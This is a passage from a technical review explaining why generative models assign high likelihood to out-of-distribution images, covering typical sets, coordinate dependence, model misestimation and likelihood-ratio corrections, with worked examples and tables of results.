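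Such a collection is a typical set. For independent draws from a source with entropy H, and a small tolerance ε, it contains every sequence of length N for which

| −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H | ≤ ε

In the example, ε is about 0.19. For any ε, however small, the set holds more than 1 − ε of the probability once the sequence is long enough.

In their paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that rankings reverse because the inputs with the highest density can be unlike typical samples. They illustrate this with a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on plain grey. The grey image has the highest density, but samples look nothing like it. In d dimensions, samples from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ lie about σ√d from the centre, because there is so much more volume further out. For images with 3,072 values and a standard deviation of 1, that distance is about 55, and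 the density at the centre is about 2^2,200 times the density at that distance.

The explanation predicts that a model will never generate the inputs it assigns the highest likelihood. This fits the high scores of plain grey and black images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) similarly found that the highest-density regions of diffusion models contain unnatural and blurry images.

Unlike coin tosses, tokens in a text are not independent, but a similar law holds for them. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) derived a property that the perplexity of any long string generated by a language model must satisfy, and supported it with experiments. Each model therefore has its own typical set of texts. A text that is typical of one model may not be typical of another, and how far their typical sets overlap is an open question.

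Typicality became a standard explanation, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists it alongside the influence of low-level image features. Choi and colleagues had also considered typicality but, according to Nalisnick and colleagues, decided it was not a crucial factor.

One objection is that the most likely input is not rare. appliedAI TransferLab, a group that reviews machine-learning research, points out that a small region at the centre of a Gaussian holds more probability than any region of the same size further out. With enough data, points would cluster most densely at the centre. The centre looks anomalous only if inputs are grouped by their distance from it. Likewise, anyone betting on one exact sequence of 100 tosses should choose all heads. That sequence seems strange because people compare it with the whole group of sequences with about ten tails.

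Typicality tests also miss unfamiliar inputs with ordinary likelihoods. Ninety heads followed by ten tails has a negative log-likelihood of exactly 0.469 bits per toss, which is the coin's entropy, so it belongs to the typical set, though nobody would take it for random tosses. Upside-down photographs and CIFAR-100 images are similar cases. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute this weakness to the typical set being defined only by the training source's entropy. An OOD source's expected negative log-likelihood is the sum of its entropy and a KL term, so a source with less entropy and a larger KL term can have the same total as the training source.

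Strictly speaking, a model's typical set is where its own samples fall, but Kamkari and colleagues found that real training images get higher likelihoods than those samples. A strict typicality test would therefore reject familiar images too. This may be why Nalisnick and colleagues got markedly better results when they estimated the entropy from training images rather than from samples.

### Density depends on the coordinates

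Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and the side length x has density 2x, so large cubes are more common than small ones. The density is 1.6 at a side length of 0.8 metres and 0.4 at 0.2 metres, so the smaller cube looks more unusual.

Someone else might record the volume of each cube instead. In general, if z = f(x) is a one-to-one function of x, the density of z is

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

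The slope f′ appears because a function that stretches a stretch of the axis spreads the same probability over a greater length. For the volume, z = x³ and the slope is 3x², so the density becomes 2/(3x). This ranks the same cubes in the opposite order:

| What is recorded | Density, side 0.2 m | Density, side 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Area of one face | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Volume | 3.33 | 0.83 |

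If the factory records the area of a face, every cube has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any of them. The chance of a side between 0.79 and 0.81 metres is still 3.2% in all three descriptions, and the chance of one between 0.19 and 0.21 metres is still 0.8%.

Le Lan and Dinh show that for almost any scoring of the inputs, there are coordinates in which the true density equals that score. Changing a single coordinate is enough, however many the input has. Requiring the data to follow a familiar distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not help, because in two or more dimensions there is always a continuous one-to-one mapping that leaves the distribution the same but swaps the densities of any two chosen points.

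They also built an example from ordinary pixel colours. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and nearly all the others are shades of black. The white pixels fall within a tiny range of colour values, while the black ones are spread over a range a thousand times larger, so the two have the same density. Density and typicality both flag one particular dark grey instead of the white pixels, which anyone looking at the picture would pick out.

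Le Lan and Dinh argue from this that an anomaly detector with unlimited data should flag the same inputs whichever coordinates describe them. TransferLab considers this principle too strong, as did the reviewers who rejected an earlier version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. TransferLab gives the example of scientists who can observe, for each particle, only the fraction of particles with a smaller value. These fractions are uniformly distributed whatever the original distribution was, so no method could use them to determine which original values were rare. A detector trained only on familiar data must therefore rely on some knowledge of the coordinates.

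Both sides accept that density scoring makes an assumption about the anomalies. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that likelihood is the best possible detector if OOD inputs are spread uniformly. But inputs that are uniform in side length are not uniform in volume, and SVHN images are certainly not spread uniformly over all possible pixel values. (The ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same slope.)

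The argument predicts that rankings will change with the representation, but not in which direction. It doesn't explain why simple images score so highly in ordinary pixel coordinates. PixelCNN shows the same reversal, but the argument doesn't directly cover it, because PixelCNN chooses each colour value from a fixed set of levels and its scores are therefore probabilities rather than densities.

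### What carries over to tokens

Renaming the entries in a vocabulary leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged, because discrete probabilities, unlike densities, are not rescaled by a change of variables. But as Le Lan and Dinh note, someone still has to decide what counts as a separate symbol, and this is affected by tokenisation, reducing words to their dictionary form, and even the choice of language.

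Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.08 to each of the replies "OK", "Ok" and "ok", and 0.15 to "yes". The negative log-likelihood is 3.6 bits for each spelling of "ok" and 2.7 bits for "yes". If the tokeniser converts everything to lower case, the three spellings merge into one token with a probability of 0.24, or 2.1 bits. This makes "ok" more likely than "yes" under the model, even though people's replies haven't changed.

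Dividing by the number of tokens makes the score also depend on the tokeniser. Suppose an English sentence has a total negative log-likelihood of 24 bits and a Finnish one has 60. If the tokeniser has whole English words in its vocabulary but breaks Finnish into small pieces, the English sentence might have 6 tokens and the Finnish one 20. The averages are then 4 bits per token for English and 3 for Finnish, so the less likely sentence has the lower perplexity even if every probability is correct.

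### High density on thin regions

Kamkari and colleagues ask how a model can give images of house numbers a high density and still never generate any. They answer that the probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a region with enormous density can have almost no probability if it is thin enough.

They illustrate this with a model that mixes two widely separated Gaussians in three-dimensional space. The familiar one is a flat disc, with width σ in two directions and a much smaller thickness ε in the third. The unfamiliar one is a needle, with length σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two, and it holds a tiny share δ of the probability. The density at the needle's centre is about δσ/ε times the density at the disc's centre. If σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁴, the needle's centre is about 100 times denser, even though only one sample in 10,000 comes from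 the needle.

The difference can be far greater in images. If the unfamiliar region is thin in k more directions than the familiar one, the density ratio becomes δ(σ/ε)^k. With k = 100 and σ/ε = 10, the unfamiliar region would still be denser even if its share δ were 10^-99.

A region's local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of independent directions in which the region extends around that point. A circle in a plane has a local dimension of 1 at every point, because one can only move along the circle. Doubling the radius of a small ball around a point multiplies the probability inside it by about two to the power of this dimension.

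Local dimension gives another reason for the one-way pattern. If the unfamiliar region had more dimensions than the training data, a high density over its large volume would give it a lot of probability, and the model would generate such images. Only a region with fewer dimensions can combine a high density with negligible probability. In a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, digits have higher likelihoods than clothes but lower estimated local dimensions, which is consistent with this explanation. A detector that uses this difference also works in several cases where likelihood fails.

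The dimension estimates are rough, however. A normalising flow formally fills every dimension, so Kamkari and colleagues count only the directions that exceed a numerical cut-off. On images, the method they adapted for diffusion models gives very different values from established estimators. They suspect their detector still works because it depends only on which images have the higher dimension.

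Dimension may also affect the training loss of diffusion models. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) proved that the denoising loss cannot fall below a limit set by the local dimension of the data. This limit is lower for simpler data, so a low denoising loss need not mean that an image is familiar.

This explanation assumes a model that is very close to perfect, but not exactly perfect. Kamkari and colleagues assume that house numbers and photographs don't overlap, so the needle is an error in the model. But training hardly penalises it. Assigning one ten-thousandth of the probability to the needle raises the average loss on familiar images by only 0.00014 bits per image, too little to notice in a test of the model's fit.

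The geometry shows that such a needle is possible, but it doesn't explain why the needle should lie exactly where the house-number images are. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that this would be an unbelievable coincidence, and turn for an explanation to earlier work on the local image features that flows tend to learn. The geometry also doesn't apply directly to DNA or text, because those inputs are discrete sequences rather than points in a continuous space. The nearest equivalent of volume is the number of sequences, as in the coin example, where only one sequence is all heads but trillions have ten tails.

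Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add that the entropy formula doesn't apply as it stands to models that place all their probability on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. These models, called injective flows, have correctly given MNIST digits lower likelihoods than clothes after training on Fashion-MNIST.

One result from Kamkari and colleagues is hard to reconcile with explanations that assume a perfect model. They trained a flow and a diffusion model on Fashion-MNIST and tested both on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The flow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.085, an almost completely reversed ranking, while the diffusion model's had 0.952. Two perfect models of the same data would assign the same likelihoods, so at least one of these must be far from the true distribution.

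## How much of the failure comes from what the models learn?

Many researchers attribute reversed rankings to errors in the trained models. In their view, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give images of house numbers a likelihood of zero. Trained models give these images too high a likelihood because most of the likelihood comes from local detail, such as smooth patches, that pictures of any subject share. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the models are wrong about unfamiliar images, and studies of flows and PixelCNN++ explain what those models rely on.

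### Every detector has blind spots

A detector computes a score from a single input and flags the input if the score falls in a certain range. Zhang and colleagues' first proposition is that for any such score, even one computed from the exact training distribution P, there is another distribution Q on which the detector does no better than chance.

We can construct Q by grouping all possible inputs by score, then moving probability between members of a group while keeping each group's total the same as under P. Inputs from Q then have the same distribution of scores as inputs from P, so every threshold flags the same share of both and the AUROC is 0.5. The proof only requires that different inputs sometimes share a score.

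Their example is a Gaussian distribution in the plane whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. If every point in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants moves to its mirror image across the horizontal axis, half the plane is left empty, but every point keeps the same density under the original Gaussian. A typicality test also misses the change because it computes its score from that density.

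Anyone who claims that a detector works must therefore specify which OOD sources it works against. Järve and colleagues, for example, assume that OOD inputs are uniformly spread when they prove that likelihood is the best detector. The proposition also holds for perfect models, so it doesn't show that trained models are wrong.

### Must the two sources overlap?

According to the typical-set account, house numbers lie where the true CIFAR-10 distribution has high density but very little total probability. This implies that the distribution could produce house numbers, however rarely. Zhang and colleagues argue that this overlap has several implausible consequences.

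If the two sources overlap, perfect detection is impossible because some inputs could have come from either, but the unavoidable error can be tiny. If a fraction δ of the CIFAR-10 source consists of house numbers, a detector that flags every house number will wrongly flag only that fraction of familiar images. By the earlier estimate, any δ above 2^-4,300 is enough to reverse the ranking, so the reversal can occur even when the error is too small to measure.

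When the two distributions overlap, a wrong model can also detect better than a perfect one. If both distributions are known, the best score for telling P from Q is the ratio p(x)/q(x), so a faulty model whose density happens to resemble this ratio will beat the true density p(x). Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source, drawing 40,000 images from it, and briefly training a smaller Glow on them. The smaller model fit the source less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it separated the source from CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

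Their last objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For long sequences of independent bits, each with a 75% chance of being 1, the typical set contains sequences with about 75% ones and leaves out the sequence of all ones. Replacing one typical sequence, such as the one with all its ones at the start, with the all-ones sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. Small size and high probability therefore can't be reasons to prefer the original set. A defender can reply that the typical set follows a simple rule, whereas the new set depends on a hand-picked swap. But this defends the rule only as an assumption about which departures matter, and doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 source contains house numbers.

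Zhang and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the CIFAR-10 source would never produce a picture of a house number, but they acknowledge that this can't be tested. The dataset's construction supports their assumption, because its builders set out to collect pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. But the typical-set account needs very little overlap, far less than one mislabelled house number per billion pictures.

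### A small error is enough

If the distributions do not overlap, we must explain why a model assigns too much likelihood to house numbers but never seems to generate them. Zhang and colleagues give a discrete version of the disc and needle example. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones, and the model wrongly moves 1% of its probability from the first group to the second, spreading it evenly. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of 1 in a million, and each familiar image has 0.99 in a million. Every unfamiliar image now ranks above every familiar one, but the average loss on familiar images rises only from 13.816 to 13.826 (in natural logarithms). With 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough to reverse the ranking.

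Kamkari and colleagues object that poor fit can't be the cause, because OOD images also get higher likelihoods than the model's own samples. But the same is true in this example, where about 99% of the model's samples are familiar images, each less likely than any unfamiliar image. The objection shows that a reversal can happen without a mismatch between the model and the images being compared with the OOD ones, but not that the model matches the original source.

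Training hardly penalises a model for assigning high density to images unlike its training data. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) proves that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density that agrees with it on every training image but is as high as one likes on a chosen list of other images. Both densities give the training set the same likelihood, so which unfamiliar images score highly depends on the model's inductive biases, the preferences that come from its architecture and training procedure.

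Both groups tested whether existing architectures could rank the datasets correctly when trained to do so. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of Fashion-MNIST clothing images while lowering that of MNIST digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of new clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Kirichenko and colleagues did the same with flows and found that the improvement did not generalize to other datasets. A flow trained to lower the likelihood of CelebA faces still assigned SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

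### Why copying neighbours pays

Information about what a picture shows does little to improve a pixel model's likelihood. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the class label can save a perfect model at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per image on average. Glow saves about 13,900 bits per image compared with storing the raw pixels. Shapes and layout help more than the class label does, but a model can save bits at almost every pixel by learning that neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

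To see what this does to the score, take a model that ignores content altogether. It only learns how often a pixel repeats the value of its left neighbour, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 255 values. Suppose half the pixels are repeats in a textured source and 90% in a smooth one. The average losses in bits per pixel are then:

| Model trained on | Loss on textured images | Loss on smooth images |
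|---|---|---|
| Textured images | 5.00 | 1.80 |
| Smooth images | 5.73 | 1.27 |

Both models assign higher likelihood to smooth images, whatever the images depict. This reproduces the one-way pattern of the swapped experiments. Training on the same source as the test images lowers the loss, but by much less than the difference in loss between the two kinds of image.

### Flows also predict pixels from their neighbours

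A flow has no next pixel to predict, but Kirichenko and colleagues show that its layers face a similar task. A coupling layer divides the image into two sets of pixels, often in a checkerboard pattern. A small network reads the first set and outputs a shift t and a scale s for each pixel in the second set. The layer then replaces each of those pixels, x, with

(x + t) × exp(s)

The log-likelihood includes the sum of all the scales s, so larger scales raise it. It falls if the final outputs are far from zero, where the Gaussian density is low. The flow can have large scales and small outputs only if x + t is close to zero, which means that −t must be a good prediction of the pixel. In a checkerboard, the neighbours above, below and on either side of each hidden pixel are all visible. A flow trained on clothes could therefore predict the hidden pixels of digits easily, even though it was never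 trained on digits.

Hiding the top or bottom half of the image should make the hidden pixels harder to predict. The first layer did predict the missing half poorly, but the later layers reproduced it almost perfectly, even for digits. The top of an unfamiliar digit can't be worked out from its bottom half alone. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer had encoded the top half in the bottom half, and that the next layer decoded it.

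They then restricted how much information could pass through the small networks. With a narrow enough bottleneck, a flow trained on clothes gave digits much lower likelihoods than clothes. The same change helped a flow trained on faces, but SVHN still scored slightly above the faces.

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, measured how well local detail could explain Glow's likelihood. They compared each pixel with the average of its neighboring pixels, estimated how common each difference was, and added up the log-likelihoods over the image. This crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the likelihood from a full Glow model. For small Glow models trained only on patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the correlation was above 0.95.

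Full Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a broad collection of web images ranked images almost identically by likelihood, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. In another test, Schirrmeister and colleagues split images into waves of light and dark, then combined the strengths of one image's waves with the positions of another's. The result looks mostly like the image that supplied the positions, but its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the strengths and below 0.05 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the positions.

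Glow does learn something about objects. Its final stage encodes the overall shape, and swapping that part of the code between two images changes which object appears. This stage's contributions to the log-likelihood are also much less correlated between models trained on different datasets, averaging 0.26 instead of 0.99. But the earlier stages' contributions vary so much more that they determine the total log-likelihood.

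The architecture also matters. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process local neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones. When trained on Fashion-MNIST, the fully connected model fit the data much worse (4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9) but was better at detecting MNIST as out-of-distribution, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.15.

### What PixelCNN++ uses on familiar and unfamiliar images

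Umapathi and colleagues found a similar dependence in PixelCNN++ by removing parts of a model trained on CIFAR-10. Its innermost layers work on a coarse grid and capture relationships between distant parts of an image. Removing the innermost block noticeably changed the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images but hardly affected that of SVHN images, which show house numbers. The model had learned some larger structure from its training images, but could assign high likelihood to house numbers without it. Removing the connections that carry the finest detail reduced likelihood the most.

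Their model trained on faces, which gives upside-down faces lower likelihoods than upright ones, made virtually no such distinction for traffic signs.

One experiment compared types of model by replacing the 3-by-3 patch around a pixel with random values and repeating this for every pixel of each test image. The likelihood fell most for PixelCNN++, less for Glow and least for a variational autoencoder. One would expect this order if PixelCNN++ depends most on neighbouring pixels, but random values also make an image unusual in other ways.

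PixelCNN++ does more than copy neighbouring pixels. A model that only copied would give plain images of every colour about the same likelihood, but PixelCNN++ gave them vastly different ones. It must have learned which colours are common, or how strongly to rely on neighbouring pixels for each colour. Among images with repeating colour patterns, compressed file sizes ranged from about 250 to 25,000 with little change in likelihood, so an image that is simple for a file compressor isn't always simple for PixelCNN++.

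### Likelihood on learned features

If local detail is the problem, likelihood should work better on a representation that discards it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by fitting a flow to the internal features of EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, instead of to the pixels. The AUROC rose from 0.060 to 0.733 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.063 to 0.9999 for CelebA against SVHN. Each image has 1,792 feature values and 3,072 pixel values, so the smaller number of dimensions alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

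Two studies from 2025 used diffusion models, which are stronger density estimators. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gives SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. Replacing the pixels with features from a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10 reversed the order, as it should be. They then tested several encoders (networks that turn an image into features) on ImageNet, each against four collections of unfamiliar images.

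Järve and colleagues trained diffusion models on ResNet-18 features for three image collections and tested them on *OpenOOD*. In the table, their results are for near-OOD and far-OOD images, while those from Ding and colleagues are averages over the four collections. The last column is for a rival score, the distance from an image's features to similar training features:

| Study and encoder | Training images | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, nearest neighbours |
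|---|---|---|---|
| Järve and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.906 / 0.930 |
| Järve and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.802 / 0.824 |
| Järve and colleagues, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200 | 0.522 / 0.638 | 0.816 / 0.932 |
| Ding and colleagues, ViT | ImageNet-1K | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| Ding and colleagues, DINOv2 | ImageNet-1K | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Ding and colleagues, DINO | ImageNet-1K | 0.872 | 0.873 |
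| Ding and colleagues, MAE | ImageNet-1K | 0.638 | 0.666 |

Järve and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.933 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so this notorious pair is no longer a problem. But likelihood is not clearly better than the simpler nearest-neighbour distance, and it is much worse on ImageNet-200. The features can't explain that gap, because the nearest-neighbour score uses the same ones. Even a simple Gaussian, which scored 0.709 and 0.772, did better than the diffusion model, and Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or poorly trained. Their CIFAR-100 model appears to have overfitted, since new in-distribution images scored differently from the training images.

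Ding and colleagues found that the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of score. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images, gave poor results with both scores. On iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, likelihood computed on MAE features had an AUROC of 0.414, which is below chance, so reversed rankings can also occur in feature space. On tissue images, likelihood detected tumours with an AUROC of 0.894 using an encoder trained on tissue, but only 0.613 using DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

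Good features also bring in outside knowledge, whereas Bishop's original proposal needed only unlabelled inputs from the familiar source. The ViT encoder was trained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection far broader than the ImageNet-1K images that defined the familiar source. ResNet-18 was trained using the class labels of its training images.

Within feature space, a better fit often improves detection. Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features and found that those with fewer bits per dimension on familiar images detected unfamiliar ones better. Järve and colleagues found that their diffusion model outperformed simpler density estimators on CIFAR-10 features. But in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, detection improved as a Gaussian mixture's fit to ImageNet features got worse.

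### What separates the two diagnoses

The success of learned features fits both explanations. An encoder that discards texture and background removes much of the entropy that makes photographs take many bits to encode, and it also prevents the model from relying on neighbouring pixels. The experiments show that likelihood can work in a suitable representation, but they don't show how a perfect model of pixels would rank the same images.

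Lowering the likelihood of digits during training is equally inconclusive. It would hardly affect the model's fit to the clothing data whether the source of that data produced digits very rarely or never.

The effect of architecture is better evidence for misestimation. The true distribution of Fashion-MNIST assigns each image only one likelihood, yet convolutional and fully connected flows rank digits in opposite ways relative to clothes. At least one must be wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which, and the flow that detects digits fits clothes less well. The near-identical rankings from Glow models trained on different datasets also suggest misestimation, because perfect models of sources that don't overlap would each give the other's images zero likelihood.

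A decisive test would require the true likelihood of a house number under the CIFAR-10 source, which nobody can compute. *Resultant* (2024) still describes the fundamental cause as unresolved, but the two explanations are compatible. The earlier split of the average loss into entropy and KL divergence holds for bad models as well as perfect ones. House numbers score well because their entropy is low and their KL divergence from the model is small. If the photographs and house numbers don't overlap, the house numbers' divergence from the true source is infinite, and their divergence from the model is so small because the model relies on local detail that both sets of images share.

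## Does subtracting a second likelihood repair the score?

Much of an image's likelihood comes from detail that images of any subject share, so several groups have tried to subtract the shared part. They score the input with a second model, the reference, and subtract its log-likelihood from the main model's. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the method is called a likelihood ratio. Measured in bits, it is how much shorter the input's encoding is under the main model than under the reference, and a small difference suggests that the input is OOD. The correction repairs the best-known reversals, but each reference works for some kinds of unfamiliar input and fails on others.

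### The best test between two known sources

Suppose we knew the probability of every input under both the familiar source, p(x), and the unfamiliar one, q(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if we flag the inputs with the largest q(x)/p(x), no other test with the same false positive rate has higher recall. This is because flagging an input adds q(x) to the recall and p(x) to the false positive rate, so the inputs with the highest ratio increase recall the most per unit of false positive rate.

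If the unfamiliar source q(x) gives every input the same probability, the ratio depends only on p(x), and plain likelihood is the best test. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, consider this a poor assumption for text. Characters drawn uniformly almost always form gibberish, while the unfamiliar texts a system receives are usually ordinary language. Nobody knows the true q(x) in advance, so every reference model is a guess at it.

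The earlier formula for the average log-likelihood shows what the subtraction does. For inputs from a source q, the average is −KL(q‖p) − H(q) under the main model p and −KL(q‖r) − H(q) under a reference r. The entropy H(q) is the same in both, so it cancels:

mean log [p(x) / r(x)] = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

For familiar inputs and a perfect main model, the average saving is KL(p‖r). The unfamiliar source therefore has the smaller average saving, as it should, only if

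KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p) < KL(p‖r)

How predictable the unfamiliar inputs are no longer matters in itself, but it now matters how well the reference fits them. Take again the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, with a perfect model of it, and use a model of a 99% coin as the reference. The table gives averages in bits per toss:

| Source | Loss, main model | Loss, reference | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
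| 50% heads | 1.74 | 3.33 | 1.59 |
| 80% heads | 0.79 | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| 90% heads (training source) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 95% heads | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Only heads | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.14 |

The ratio corrects the ranking of the 95% coin and the all-heads source. But the 80% coin and the fair coin now score as more normal than the real one, although plain likelihood ranked them correctly. This reference works only if the unfamiliar coins land heads more often than the real one.

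### A background model trained on mutated inputs

Ren and colleagues assume that every input has a background part, which follows general statistics such as GC-content, and a part with patterns specific to the training data. The log-likelihood then splits into a sum over the background positions and a sum over the specific ones. If the main model p and the background model r predict the background equally well, those terms cancel, which leaves

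log [p(x) / r(x)] ≈ Σ log [p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / r(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)], summed over the specific positions

One can sum over all positions without marking which are background, because the background terms cancel. Suppose the background model has learned only that G and C each have a probability of 0.3. Where the main model also relies only on these frequencies, a G contributes log₂(0.3/0.3), or 0 bits. Inside a pattern typical of the known bacteria, the main model might give the G a probability of 0.9, which contributes 1.58 bits. A fragment rich in G and C but without such patterns therefore gains nothing from its composition.

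To obtain the background model, Ren and colleagues train the same architecture on damaged copies of the training data. They select each position with a fixed probability, the mutation rate, and replace its letter or pixel value with a random one. This destroys longer patterns but largely preserves the overall composition. (The cancellation is only approximate, since mutating a tenth of the letters changes a GC-content of 60% to 59%.) They optionally add a penalty on large weights, which also discourages the model from learning detailed patterns. The AUROCs are averages over ten runs:

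| Training and OOD data | Plain likelihood | Ratio, mutation only | Ratio, mutation and weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria, new bacteria | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 |

The likelihood ratio removes both image reversals. It also improves detection for bacteria, but the detector is still weak, since catching 80% of the fragments from new classes means also flagging 47% of those from known classes. The ratio hardly depends on GC-content, so that confounder doesn't explain the remaining errors. New classes are harder to detect when they are genetically close to a known class (the correlation between genetic distance and AUROC is 0.57).

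The method needs no OOD data for training, but Ren and colleagues used some to choose the mutation rate and the penalty. They tuned on the bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 and on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10. For Fashion-MNIST, they used NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. Rates of 0.1 to 0.2 worked well in most experiments, but the Fashion-MNIST model usually needed 0.3.

They also tuned without any real OOD data, using training images with 2% of their pixels mutated as stand-ins. They chose a rate of 0.1 with a strong penalty, which gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST. But in their published tuning results, the same setting has an AUROC of only 0.414 on NotMNIST, where even the best setting reached only 0.798. A background model that repairs the ranking for digits can therefore leave it reversed for letters.

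One of the comparison methods was a classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from mutated ones. A perfect classifier would compute the same ratio, because its odds are the probability under one source divided by the probability under the other. Yet the trained classifier's AUROC was 0.455 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. The digits come from neither source, so training left its output on them largely undetermined. The theoretical justification for the likelihood ratio doesn't cover such inputs either, so its success on digits must depend partly on how PixelCNN++ happens to generalise.

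### An ordinary file compressor as the reference

A reference need not be a neural network. In Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, it is a lossless image compressor such as PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF. A compressor that encodes an image x in L(x) bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2 to the power −L(x), because short codes must be reserved for few images. The saving is then

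L(x) + log₂ p(x)

divided by the number of values in the image. A simple image that compresses to a small file needs a correspondingly high likelihood to count as familiar.

The idea came from the finding that images with smaller compressed files tend to get higher likelihoods. When Serrà and colleagues averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, its likelihood rose steadily. Across a dozen image collections, compressed size had a correlation of −0.90 or stronger with the log-likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10. Compressed size alone, used as the OOD score, gave an AUROC of 0.077 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 0.083 from a PixelCNN++ likelihood.

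Measurements from Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, allow a worked example. They report average code lengths for a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10, for the compressor FLIF, and for a model restricted to nearby pixels. In bits per dimension, these give:

| Test images | Full PixelCNN | FLIF | Saved over FLIF | Local model | Saved over local model |
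|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 4.19 | 1.07 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.93 | 0.80 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 4.44 | 1.11 | 3.35 | 0.02 |

PixelCNN uses almost one bit less per value for SVHN house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs, the familiar reversal. FLIF also uses fewer bits for SVHN, by a larger margin. Subtracting PixelCNN's bits from FLIF's leaves a saving of 0.80 bits for SVHN and 1.07 for CIFAR-10, so SVHN scores lower.

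On average, however, CelebA faces now look slightly more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs. The model also saves bits over FLIF on average in all three collections, so flagging only images with a negative saving, one of the rules Serrà and colleagues suggest, would be a mistake. A threshold set from the savings on familiar images avoids that mistake.

Serrà and colleagues' own AUROCs, with models trained on CIFAR-10 and FLIF as the compressor, cover more collections:

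| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, ratio | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
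| CIFAR-10, held out | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works best on the simplest images. It detects faces reasonably well here, though the PixelCNN++ and the image preparation differ from those in the worked example. The last row is a control, since held-out CIFAR-10 images are not OOD and should score 0.5. Glow's ratio gives 0.618 because Serrà and colleagues took the scores for familiar images from the training set, which Glow fits slightly better than new images. Part of Glow's apparent success on CIFAR-100 must therefore come from overfitting. PixelCNN++ passes the control, and its ratio barely detects CIFAR-100.

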